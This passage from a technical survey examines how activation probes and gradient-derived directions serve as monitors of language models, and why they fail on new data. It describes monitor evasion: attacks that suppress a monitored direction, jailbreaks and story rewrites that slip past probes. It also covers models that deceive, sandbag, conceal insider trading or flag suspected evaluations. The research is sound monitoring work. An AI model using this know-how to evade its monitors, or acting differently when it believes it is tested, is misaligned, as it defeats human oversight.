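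Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, found evidence for this explanation in four models that judged statements as true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the effect. Ahmad and colleagues gradually moved these neurons from their normal values to their values for the opposite statement. The contributions of 68 of 81 later components changed roughly linearly, and 52 of the 68 counteracted the original neurons. A backup that switched on only after a failure would more likely produce a bend. The study covered one task and measured the answer at a single token.

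Ahmad and colleagues also point out that setting a component to zero does not necessarily neutralise it. Suppose a neuron has the value 5 for a true statement and 3 for the matching false one, so the neutral value is 4. Zero is four times as far from neutral as 3 is, in the same direction, so setting the neuron to zero gives the later layers an exaggerated signal for "false". Projecting out a direction can cause the same problem, which is a reason to reset the activation along that direction to a midpoint instead, as Karvonen and Marks did for race and gender.

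### The subspace patching illusion

Ablation and patching can also make an unused direction look important. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a small network that copies its input $x$ to its output. It has three hidden units:

$$h = (x, 0, x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3 .$$

Only the third unit passes on the signal. The first varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and the second could affect the output but is always zero.

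Suppose we run the network on $x = 1$ and patch in the component along $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ from a run on $x = 5$. The hidden activation changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the input had been 5. The component along this direction varies with the input because of the first unit and affects the output through the second. The direction doesn't involve the third unit. Ablation is equally misleading. Projecting out the same direction turns (1, 0, 1) into (0.5, −0.5, 1), and the output drops to zero.

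Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2. The model had to complete sentences in which Mary and John go shopping and John then hands something to someone, where the correct next word is "Mary". The researchers used distributed alignment search to find a direction for the order of the names in one MLP layer, which processes each token separately. Patching along this direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, but patching the whole layer increased it by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that the layer's output weights ignore, patching along the rest reduced the preference by only 13.5%.

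Directions in the residual stream did better on this test. Patching the whole residual stream activation reduced the preference by 123.6%, so on average it reversed. Patching only along a model gradient, taken from the attention scores of the heads that copy the name, reduced it by 111.5%.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that intuitive and desirable explanations can also count as illusions under this definition, and that the practical examples are artefacts of how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the directions. Makelov and colleagues themselves note that in the toy network the distinction depends on the choice of coordinates. Rotating the hidden units can make the "illusory" direction the one that passes on the signal.

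In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) propose a more general test that compares the effect of patching a direction with that of patching the whole activation. They prove that, to first order, the effects of an activation's perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest of the activation moves the output in the opposite direction. On one set of film reviews, a direction learned by distributed alignment search changed Qwen2.5-0.5B's output three times as much as the whole activation did. The usual training objective keeps rewarding larger effects. Training the direction to match the effect of the whole activation instead removed most of the excess.

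An intervention can create activations that no ordinary input produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* uses the term "hidden pathways" for routes that become active only under such conditions. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that in a real network there is no ground truth about which interventions succeed for the right reason.

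### When correlation is enough

Developers who only want to detect a property of the input, or something the model represents, do not need a direction that the model uses, as long as the direction stays correlated with what they want to detect in the traffic they monitor.

Probes can recover useful information that a model fails to express in its answers. Ding and Zhang gave eight models 80 questions whose stated evidence contradicted common sense, for instance that smoking prevents lung cancer. Linear probes recovered the answer supported by the evidence at least 96.9% of the time, while the models answered correctly only 35% to 52.5% of the time. A detector that only predicted the models' answers would have missed this information. But probes trained on one phrasing of the questions averaged only 67% on other phrasings.

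If a direction only correlates with a behaviour, developers cannot conclude from a low score that the behaviour will not occur. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, ablating the direction left 9 of 21 derailed responses in one test and 5 of 23 in the other. An attack that suppressed only that direction could therefore preserve roughly a fifth to two fifths of the behaviour while giving the monitor nothing to detect. If the model did not use the direction, an attack could erase the monitor's signal without changing the behaviour.

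## How activation-derived monitors fail on new data

The correlation that a probe or mean difference relies on can fail to hold on new data, often because the two groups of training examples also differed in topic, format or wording.

### Harmful and harmless prompts from different sources

Researchers often take harmful prompts from one public dataset and harmless ones from another. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained classifiers on such data, using the last token's activation in seven open models. The harmless prompts came from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, and the harmful ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. Accuracy was above 98% on held-out prompts from the same datasets. They then tested the classifiers on three new datasets: Dolly, which is harmless, and HarmBench and AdvBench, which are harmful. The results for two of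 the models were:

| Model and harmful training set | Accuracy, same datasets | Dolly flagged | HarmBench flagged | AdvBench flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, BeaverTailsEval | 99.5% | 14.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 5.8% | 7.5% | 15.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B, BeaverTailsEval | 100.0% | 20.8% | 16.5% | 21.7% |
| Gemma-3-27B, ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 10.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% |

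Across all seven models, accuracy fell by 56 to 99 points on the two harmful datasets and by 4 to 21 points on Dolly.

A new threshold probably would not solve the problem, because the classifier probably also ranked harmful and harmless prompts poorly. In nine of the 14 combinations of model and training set, it flagged a larger share of the harmless Dolly prompts than of the harmful HarmBench prompts. Grammatical form may be part of the reason. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while Alpaca, HarmBench and AdvBench consist mostly of instructions. A classifier that had learned to tell questions from instructions would do well on the original test but miss most of the new harmful prompts.

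Other experiments also suggest that the classifiers relied on surface patterns. A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, achieved 84% to 100% accuracy on the original datasets. Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt with something innocent while keeping its structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The classifiers still flagged 63% to 92% of these prompts. When GPT-4o also paraphrased the prompts, the classifiers correctly judged 83% to 100% of them harmless. The classifiers also flagged 40% to 80% of harmless prompts with violent vocabulary, such as a question about killing a Python process.

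The training data in these experiments contained no harmless prompts in the style of the harmful ones, so a classifier could label every training prompt correctly by style alone. The experiments therefore don't show that the activations lack information about harm.

### Holding out whole datasets

As with the confound in the toy résumé example, held-out prompts from the same datasets cannot reveal this problem. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured its size with 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. They include harmful requests, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), prompt injections (instructions hidden in material that the model reads) and harmless traffic. Two of the datasets are closely related, so Fomin merged them, leaving 17. In leave-one-dataset-out testing, one trains a probe on all the datasets except $D_i$, tests it on $D_i$, and repeats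 this for every $i$:

$$\text{result}_i = \text{metric}\big(f_{\mathcal{D}\setminus D_i},\, D_i\big).$$

The table compares this with ordinary cross-validation, which splits the prompts at random.

| Model | AUROC, random split | AUROC, whole datasets held out |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

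The four models score almost the same on the random split, which hides large differences between them. Results for individual datasets varied even more. With Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on one dataset fell from 94.5% to 69.1% when the probe had not trained on it, but accuracy on another fell only from 97.9% to 96.7%. On InjecAgent, a collection of attacks hidden in the output of software tools, the probe caught 98.9% of attacks with Llama-3.1-8B and none with Qwen-3.5-2B.

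Eleven of the 17 datasets are entirely harmful or entirely harmless, so a probe can label their prompts correctly just by identifying the dataset. A linear classifier identified a prompt's dataset from its activation 89.1% of the time. But the gap between the two tests also appeared on datasets with both kinds of prompt, averaging 12.5 points across five of them.

Removing the directions that identify the dataset did not fix this in Fomin's tests. Projecting out the top 16 lowered performance on held-out datasets by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions changed almost nothing. Removing the dataset directions improved detection by 21.4 points on one set of email attacks but lowered it by 34.4 points on InjecAgent, which suggests that some of them also carry information about the attack. Six other standard remedies, including adversarial training and several ways of reweighting the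 examples, improved performance by at most 0.7 points.

More flexible detectors did not help either. On Llama-3.1-8B, a small neural network had an AUROC of 0.841 on held-out datasets, compared with 0.912 for the linear probe. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) similarly advises against using nonlinear probes to improve a weak result, because at the sample sizes typical of an audit, noise hurts their performance more than the added flexibility helps it.

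Fomin also looked for individual shortcuts among sparse autoencoder features. If $w_j$ is the weight of feature $j$ in the full classifier and $w_j^{(-i)}$ is its weight when dataset $i$ is left out, the feature's retention is

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}.$$

Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 had a retention below 0.5, so they lost more than half their weight, or changed sign, when some dataset was left out. Removing all 14 lowered AUROC by only 0.1 points, probably because other features carried similar information. Deleting a few suspicious features is therefore unlikely to repair a probe.

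The leave-one-dataset-out AUROC values above pool the scores of 17 separately trained probes, so they may be low partly because the probes' scores are on different scales. Fomin chose each model's layer by its accuracy on the held-out datasets, which makes the results slightly too good. To avoid this bias, developers should choose the layer and threshold using only the training datasets. The estimate will still be too optimistic if the datasets resemble each other more than they resemble real traffic, and it does not measure performance against attackers who adapt to the monitor.

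A developer with only one dataset can hold out groups of related examples, such as all the prompts written from one template. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* recommends this as the default. It also suggests comparing the result with the result from a random split, since the difference is an easy way to measure how much the probe benefits from shared templates.

Even after these losses, probes can compete with classifiers that read the text. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 3.7% of harmless prompts, Fomin's probes caught 59.5% of jailbreaks and 53.1% of indirect prompt injections from datasets they had not trained on. Meta's safety classifier LlamaGuard caught 28.9% and 27.4%, and wrongly flagged 3.0% of harmless prompts. But LlamaGuard caught 97.4% of plainly harmful requests, compared with 64.7% for the probes.

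### Text about deception

A deception probe can also respond to deception as a topic of conversation rather than to the model deceiving anyone. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for dangerous behaviour, trained a probe on Llama-3.3-70B in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*. Each training pair used the same true fact as the response, but one set of instructions told the model to be honest and the other told it to be deceptive. The probe distinguished honest from deceptive responses well in more complicated scenarios, including one where the model conceals insider trading. However, its scores were far lower on ordinary chat responses unrelated to deception. Apollo concluded that the probe might partly be detecting "deception-related" text.

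Apollo set its threshold to allow false alarms on at most 1% of neutral chat. If honest conversations about deception score higher than neutral chat, that threshold will produce more false alarms on them. The choice of training data also matters. A probe that Apollo trained on role-playing scenarios distinguished deceptive responses from honest ones but not from ordinary chat.

Matching the text of the honest and deceptive examples makes this kind of error easier to find. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, tested their deception probes partly on 27 scenarios in which the question and answer are identical in both versions, and only the background information makes the answer honest or deceptive. The probe reads only the answer's tokens, though the activations there can still leak information from the background text.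 For sycophancy, Bajwa and Poesio labelled the model's agreement with a correct user as honest, so a probe that had only learned to detect agreement would misclassify those cases.

Bajwa and Poesio also compared mean differences with logistic probes on data outside the training distribution. Logistic probes were better at detecting deception and high-stakes conversations, but mean differences were better at detecting sycophancy. They attribute this reversal partly to the data, so neither method is the safer choice for every concept.

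### Different kinds of deception

A single word such as "deception" can also cover several behaviours that a model represents differently. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) applied Apollo's training method to Gemma 2 9B and tested the probes on ten deception datasets. They trained all the probes on simple facts but varied the instructions. The baseline probe used a generic pair, which told the model to pretend to be an honest or a deceptive person. Other probes used instructions about a specific kind of deception, such as bluffing, concealment or lying under pressure. The researchers left out the last five tokens of each response so that the probes could not detect whether the statement turned out to be true.

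| Test data | AUROC, generic probe | AUROC, best specific probe |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion game with explicit lies | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Doubling down on a lie | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Lies about known facts under pressure | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Average of all ten datasets | 0.689 | 0.797 |

The generic probe scored 0.374, which is worse than chance, so it tended to rank honest responses above deceptive ones. In one example, the model played a Boeing spokesperson and truthfully answered an airline executive's question about software problems with the 737 MAX, but the probe flagged the response. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may respond to a model departing from its role, here by telling the truth when the role called for a lie. Reversing the probe's sign would improve its score on this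 dataset but lower it on most of the others.

The researchers chose the best specific probe for each dataset using that dataset's labels, which exaggerates the benefit. The best single probe, chosen on separate validation data, averaged only 0.721. To test whether a probe can be matched to a kind of deception in advance, they generated a test set for each of 16 kinds. The matching probe beat the generic one on 12 and ranked among the top three on eight, compared with an expected three if the rankings were random. They also split each of the ten original datasets in half. The probe that was best on one half was also best on the other 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. Matching therefore helps, but unevenly, and developers can only use it if they know which kind of deception to expect.

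The activations contained enough information for detection. When the researchers trained probes on each dataset, nine of the ten had an AUROC of at least 0.993 on held-out examples. Some of this performance may come from the shortcuts that leave-one-dataset-out testing exposes, since each probe was tested on examples from the dataset it was trained on.

They also trained 2,000 probes with different settings to see which settings mattered most. The pair of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the layer explained 2.7%, the set of facts 2.5% and the choice of tokens 0.6%. In Llama-3.3-70B, the instructions explained 71.0%. These shares depend on how widely each setting varied. The sets of facts were fairly similar, so the result does not mean that training data in general has little effect.

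### Changes of style

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) tested whether probes on Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters still work when the same concept appears in a different style. The probes had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on clean data, but their performance collapsed when the style changed. Adding several styles to the training data raised the average AUROC to between 0.979 and 0.983 on styles absent from training. The original probes had seemed less robust in larger models, but this pattern disappeared with the more varied training data.

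The study also ruled out the possibility that the probes measure uncertainty instead of deception. A model may be less certain of its next word when it lies, but adjusting the probes' scores for this uncertainty changed AUROC by at most 0.004.

Probes restricted to one dimension of the activations had an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.80, while those that could use five or more dimensions recovered the signal. Deception therefore seems to be spread over several weak features. A probe combines these features into a single direction, and many different combinations work equally well on the training data but differ in how well they work on other data.

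### Components that transfer

In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) studied whether a direction learned from one kind of deception can detect other kinds. They trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B's activations from role-playing dialogues and tested them on sandbagging and on two datasets about concealed insider trading, Report and Confirm.

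They rescaled the activations and found the 100 principal components along which the training data varied most. If $u_k$ is component $k$ and $S$ is a subset of the components, the probe's score is

$$\sum_{k\in S} w_k\,(u_k^\top x),$$

where the weights $w_k$ come from logistic regression on the role-playing data. This is still a projection onto one direction, $\sum_{k\in S} w_k u_k$, so the monitor costs no more to run.

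A greedy search tested how well a subset of components could do. It started with no components and repeatedly added the one that most improved AUROC on the target dataset. It used target labels to choose components, but the weights always came from the role-playing data. On average, the search chose 15 components for Report, 8 for Confirm and 14 for sandbagging.

| Probe | AUROC, Report | AUROC, sandbagging |
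|---|---|---|
| Role-playing data, full activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Role-playing data, components chosen by description | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Role-playing data, components chosen with target labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Trained on the target data | 0.936 | 0.869 |

So the role-playing data contained a direction that transfers, but ordinary training did not find it. When Yoo and Skapars kept the components with the largest weights in the original probe, the new probe transferred no better than the original. Keeping the components with the most variance also did poorly on these two targets.

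Even choosing the components that best separate the target data can fail, and this method performed below chance on sandbagging. This can happen if a component separates honest from deceptive responses in both datasets but in opposite directions, because the weight learned from the role-playing data then has the wrong sign for the target data.

A developer usually has no labels for the target data, so Yoo and Skapars tried choosing components by their meaning. For each component, they gave a language model the eight training examples with the highest values and the eight with the lowest. The model described how the two groups differed and rated from 1 to 10 how well that difference would carry over to other situations. No component scored above 6, and 19 received a 6 in two separate runs. A probe using these 19 closed 78% of the gap between the original probe and the label-guided selection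 on Report, and 25% on sandbagging. On Confirm, the original probe already had an AUROC of 0.874, which left little room for improvement.

Removing components works because the probe can't rely on a confound that is no longer in its input. Removing the phrasing coordinate would have fixed Fisher's discriminant in the earlier numerical example for the same reason. It is difficult to know which components to remove. The experiment covers one model and one training dataset, and Yoo and Skapars did not test whether the model itself uses the chosen components.

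### Probes for high-stakes conversations

Some probes do generalise well. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to recognise conversations, such as those about medical problems, in which the model's actions could have serious consequences. The training data was entirely synthetic, but the best probes averaged an AUROC above 0.91 on six outside datasets, which included medical records, real conversations with chatbots and requests to use software tools.

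How the team built the training data probably contributed to this. When they asked GPT-4o directly for high-stakes and low-stakes prompts, it relied too much on particular words, so they had it invent situations first, then write prompts for each one in varied tones, lengths, languages and styles. They removed examples with ambiguous labels and examples that a word-counting classifier could classify from a few telltale words. Both classes came from the same generator and covered a similar range of styles, so a probe could not separate them by recognising their source.

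Adding only 32 labelled examples from the intended setting to the synthetic data noticeably improved performance again. With more of these examples, the probes outperformed the best prompted language model. The synthetic data still helped even when there were 256 examples from the intended setting.

Despite its high AUROC, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations when false alarms were limited to 1%, compared with 55% for the best language-model classifier. The probe required about a millionth as much computation as the language-model classifiers, so the team suggests using it as a first filter that passes uncertain cases to a more computationally intensive classifier.

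The test may also have been easier than real monitoring. GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test data, so the probe may have learned GPT-4o's way of labelling high stakes, although human labels largely agreed with GPT-4o's. The team also removed ambiguous conversations from the test sets. Individual words still sometimes misled the probe, which flagged a message about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit, but not the same message without the word "emergency".

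### The Gemini probes

Google's probes for detecting cyberattack requests had to handle several kinds of distribution shift at once. Kramár and colleagues trained them on short attacks, ordinary harmless prompts, harmless security questions that closely resemble attacks, and multi-turn conversations, some of which gradually became malicious. They left very long prompts and jailbreaks out of training, so these tested whether the probes could generalise.

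To avoid the dilution that plain averaging causes on long prompts, the team's selected probe first passes each token's activation through a small neural network, which produces a score $v_j$ and a weight $\alpha_j$. It then computes a weighted average over each window of ten tokens and takes the largest:

$$\text{score} = \max_t \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t}\alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t}\alpha_j}.$$

The full version uses ten sets of scores and weights. It no longer corresponds to a single concept direction, although it still reads activations from one layer.

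| Detector | Long attacks missed | False alarms, long harmless prompts | Multi-turn attacks missed | Jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, plain average | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 70.5% |
| Attention probe, whole prompt | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 2.4% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 3.3% |
| Selected probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 8.7% |

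The attention probes weight tokens in a similar way but combine them over the whole prompt. Training one on long prompts fixed the long-prompt problem but took 22 times as much compute. The selected probe did almost as well without training on long prompts. A better architecture can therefore replace some training data if developers know how the new inputs will differ.

Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad generalisation requires diverse training data as well as the right architecture. They chose thresholds on a validation set whose harmless prompts were unrelated to programming, then tested for false alarms on programming prompts. A threshold that worked for only one type of traffic would have done badly in this test.

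Combining the probe with a language model worked better than using either alone. The system passed a prompt to Gemini 2.5 Flash only when the probe's output was uncertain, which happened for about 8% of prompts. The combination had a lower error rate than running Flash on every prompt, at a small fraction of the cost.

Attacks written to evade monitors remained difficult to detect. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote cyberattack requests as stories, the selected probe missed 42.5% of them and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 20.7%. The linear probe that took the maximum of a moving average missed 14.2%, but it wrongly flagged 75.4% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

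## How gradient-derived directions fail on new data

A direction that the model uses might avoid some of these failures. A probe can rely on anything that correlated with the concept in its training data, but if the model depends on some quantity to do a task, that quantity should matter however the prompt is worded. The best evidence for this comes from work on predicting whether a model's answers are correct. There is much less evidence about misbehaviour, and model gradients also have weaknesses.

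### Predicting correct answers

Huang and colleagues studied five tasks with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In one of them, the model reads a prompt like "Anna and Ben were working at the library. Ben decided to give a book to" and must output the name that appears only once. To do this, it computes whether that name came first or second. The researchers located this position variable in the activations with distributed alignment search, using only prompts that the model answered correctly. They then predicted the model's success on new prompts in two ways.

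Counterfactual simulation copies the position variable from the new prompt into a prompt that the model has already answered correctly. Suppose that in the old prompt Clara and David are at a station and Clara gives something away, so the answer is David, the second name. If the new prompt's variable encodes "first", the model should now answer Clara. Repeating this with many old prompts estimates

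$$P(y \mid v) = \mathbb{E}_b\big[P(y \mid v, b)\big],$$

where $y$ is the expected answer, $v$ is the copied variable and $b$ is everything else in the activation. The estimate is high if the variable determines the answer whatever the background.

Value probing uses fewer resources because it needs no old prompts at test time. It trains a linear classifier to predict "first" or "second" from the position variable, and its score for a new prompt is the probability of the likelier value. A score of 0.98 suggests the model has computed the position clearly, while 0.55 suggests it has not. Unlike an ordinary correctness probe, neither method needs examples of wrong answers.

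The table shows AUROC for seven of the ten changes the researchers tested. The confidence column gives the best of four scores based on the model's output probabilities.

| Task and change | Confidence | Probe, last token | Probe, causal variable | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a price within a range? New currency | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.693 | 0.777 | 0.856 |
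| Unrepeated name, Chinese names | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.806 | 0.611 | 0.997 |
| Country of a city, new language | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.910 | 0.691 | 0.939 |
| Country of a city, unusual examples | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.917 | 0.652 | 0.931 |
| Multiple choice, distracting option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.694 | 0.774 | 0.810 |
| Hiding knowledge of Harry Potter, longer passage | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.828 | 0.846 | 0.860 |
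| Hiding knowledge of Harry Potter, new wording | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.650 | 0.649 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method for eight of the ten changes and produced the 13.84% average gain mentioned earlier. Its advantage over confidence scores grew with the size of the change. In the city task, the researchers put two example cities from a single country in the prompt. With Vietnamese cities, the model's accuracy barely fell, and the confidence method scored 0.933 and counterfactual simulation 0.932. With cities from Suriname, accuracy fell from 90% to 72%. The confidence method's score dropped to 0.739, but counterfactual simulation still scored 0.931.

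The two probe columns are the most relevant to monitors because they use the same kind of classifier on different features. In the price, name and city tasks, the causal variable is not at the last token. Across the six changes to those tasks, the probe's AUROC averaged 0.70 at the last token and 0.81 on the causal variable. An exception was the reworded name task, where a probe on background features scored 0.749 and the probe on the causal variable scored 0.665. In the other two tasks, the variable is at the last token, so the two probes are nearly identical.

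These features came from a search that trains directions by intervening on the model, so the results don't show that a raw gradient would do as well. The search also requires researchers to know roughly how the model solves the task. Every change left the task intact, so the same mechanism could still produce the right answer. But misconduct in a new setting might come from a different mechanism. The Harry Potter task, in which the model must follow an instruction to withhold information, is the closest to a safety problem, and the advantage there was small or absent.

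Some variables in early layers strongly controlled the model's answers but predicted correctness poorly, probably because the model computes them whether or not its answer is correct.

### Saturation

Suppose a model refuses a request with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2h}},$$

where $h$ measures how harmful the request is. For a borderline request with $h = 0.5$, the slope of $p$ is 0.39. For a blatant one with $h = 4$, the model refuses 99.97% of the time and the slope is only 0.0007. A monitor that computes a new gradient for each request and flags large slopes would catch the borderline request and miss the blatant one.

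Differentiating the log-odds of refusal instead solves the problem in this case, because they equal $2h$ and their slope is 2 everywhere. But outputs can also level off inside the network. Suppose two warning signs $a$ and $b$ are each 1 if present and 0 if absent, and a later layer computes $\min(1,\, 0.9(a+b))$. If each training prompt contains only one sign, the slopes with respect to $a$ and $b$ are both 0.9 on those prompts, but they are zero on a new prompt with both signs. Removing one sign from the new prompt lowers the result only from 1 to 0.9, so ablating the signs one at a time would also understate their importance.

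Saturation can affect how researchers build a fixed direction, even though the monitor needs no new gradients once it is running. Saturated prompts contribute almost nothing to an average gradient, so borderline prompts largely determine its direction.

The kernel detector in a recursive feature machine scores an activation by its similarity to the training examples, which falls exponentially with distance along the directions the kernel counts. Far from all the training examples, both the score and its gradient approach zero. Zero is also the label for "concept absent", so the detector would treat a very unfamiliar activation as harmless. Projecting onto the top eigenvector avoids this problem because a projection does not shrink with distance from the training examples.

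### Curvature

As the earlier example with $s = q^2$ showed, a gradient can be far off after a large change. Computed at $q = 2$, it gives the straight-line estimate $4q - 4$:

| $q$ | Estimate | Actual output | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| 6 | 20 | 36 | 16 |
| −2 | −12 | 4 | 16 |

The error is $(q-2)^2$, so doubling the distance between $q$ and 2 quadruples it. If $q$ stays positive on new inputs, the monitor's estimate still ranks them correctly, and the developers only need a new threshold. But if $q$ can be negative, the ranking is wrong, and changing the threshold would not fix it.

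Yan and colleagues make the same point about Jacobians in general: the range in which one is usable shrinks as curvature increases.

### The choice of output

A model can recognise that a request is harmful and comply anyway. Let the activation be $(c, r)$, where $c$ is +1 if the model recognises harm and −1 if it does not, and $r$ is +1 if it is about to refuse and −1 if it is about to comply. In training, the model refuses exactly the requests it recognises as harmful, so $r = c$. The gradient of the refusal score is (0, 1), and this direction perfectly separates the training requests the model recognises as harmful from the rest.

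Now a jailbreak produces the activation (1, −1). The gradient direction gives it a score of −1, the same as a harmless request. The mean difference is (2, 2), which scores harmful training requests at 4, harmless ones at −4 and the jailbreak at 0. That score is ambiguous, but it at least differs from a harmless request's. The gradient direction would be the right choice for predicting whether the model will refuse, but a bad one for detecting successful jailbreaks.

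Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026) measured something similar with the Jacobian lens in *Silent Alarm*. They compared 313 forbidden requests with 320 harmless prompts that use alarming words. At the last token before the response, they counted how many of the lens's top 100 words at each layer were on a list of 170 words about risk, illegality and refusal, and how many were on a list of 47 words that suggest compliance.

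| Model | AUROC, safety words | AUROC, compliance words | Harmful responses to forbidden requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.975 | 0.662 | 2.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.979 | 0.242 | 6.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.973 | 0.497 | 4.8% |
| Qwen3-4B with extra safety training | 0.976 | 0.503 | 34.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.895 | 0.597 | 20.4% |
| Qwen3-4B with the refusal direction removed | 0.593 | 0.838 | 90.4% |

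The compliance words were more common on forbidden requests in Gemma, probably because its polite refusals use similar vocabulary, but more common on harmless requests in Qwen3-8B. A monitor built on those words would therefore have failed in some models, even though safety words worked well in the same activations.

Qwen3-1.7B is a fairly clear case of recognition without refusal. The 34.5% for the safety-trained model is less reliable because its responses called the request illegal and then offered an alternative, which the automatic grader may have mistaken for harmful help.

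The last row has two possible explanations. Prosvirnin and colleagues conclude that this model barely distinguishes dangerous requests internally. Alternatively, the model may still distinguish them but no longer prepare to refuse, which would also affect the result because the word list includes refusal words. Their paper cites earlier evidence that harmfulness and refusal have separate directions and that jailbreaks can suppress the refusal signal while leaving the harmfulness signal intact. A probe on the same activations could have helped decide between these explanations, but the study has no probe baseline.

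The high scores may also be somewhat inflated, because the forbidden and harmless prompts came from different datasets and the researchers limited the word lists to words they had seen in the lens's output for these same models.

The choice of which output to differentiate also matters. *JLD* (2026) fitted Jacobian lenses to an image model and measured the overlap between the subspaces they read, where 1 means identical. Lenses fitted with 10 and 100 images had an overlap of 0.877, while lenses fitted using the derivatives of the next block and the final output had an overlap of only 0.510.

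### The texts in the average

If a model is curved, its average gradient depends on the texts that researchers average over. In the toy résumé screener with $s = 3q + gq$ and equal numbers of men and women, the average gradient is $(\bar q, 3)$, where $\bar q$ is average experience. Junior applicants with $\bar q = 1$ give (1, 3), and senior ones with $\bar q = 5$ give (5, 3). The cosine between the two is 0.76. Collecting more junior résumés would make the estimate of (1, 3) more precise but wouldn't bring it closer to (5, 3).

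Jacobian lenses fitted on different languages can give different readings of the same activations. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Readout Prism*, fitted lenses on English and on Chinese web text and applied them to the same activations from 80 prompts. In Qwen3.5-9B, the two lenses gave different top words for 51% to 80% of the prompts, depending on the layer. In Ministral-3-8B, they differed for 64% to 100%, while two lenses fitted on separate texts in the same language differed for only 1% to 10%. In Qwen, fitting on 300 texts instead of 100 barely changed the disagreement. Adding texts of one kind does not supply another kind, so this is compatible with the finding in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that the number of texts has little qualitative effect.

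Sometimes the lenses disagree only in the word they give for the same concept. When a Chinese prompt asked for the capital of the United Kingdom, the English lens gave "London" and the Chinese lens gave the Chinese word for London. To measure how common this is, He and colleagues split each word's score into contributions from features that related words share. Where the top words differed, the same feature made the largest contribution to both in 44% of the Qwen cases and about 60% of the Ministral cases, so the lenses often pointed to a similar concept. A person reading the words might not mind the difference, but a monitor that counts English words such as "fake" could miss the signal.

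For safety work, one suggested test is to vary how often the texts used for fitting discuss oversight, and check whether the same activation then appears to show more or less awareness of being tested.

### Shortcuts that the model uses

A gradient can also accurately reflect a bad rule. In the earlier worked example, when the model refused blunt requests instead of harmful ones, its gradient correctly pointed along bluntness and was useless for detecting harm once bluntness and harm were no longer correlated.

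The model that Donnelly and colleagues trained to mark suspected evaluations relies on a rule of this kind. It added its marker to 99.7% of answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but to only 5.0% on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. Both are tests, but only MMLU looks like an exam. When the system prompt stated that the model was being evaluated, the rate on HarmBench rose to 94.3%, so the model was able to mark those answers. A monitor that perfectly tracked what this model uses would detect whether the model treats a prompt as a test, which can differ from whether the prompt is one.

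Shortcuts also limit how much a monitor adds to the model's own defences. If a model refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests, a monitor that exactly reproduces its judgment flags the same 90 and misses the other ten. A less accurate monitor that catches 80% of harmful requests, with errors independent of the model's, would catch about eight of those ten. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) reports the result in its title for monitors compared at a matched false-alarm rate. Those monitors include mean differences and probes, so activation-derived directions can also inherit the model's mistakes. But a model gradient inherits them by design, whereas a probe trained on independent labels might correct them.

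### Tests on safety data

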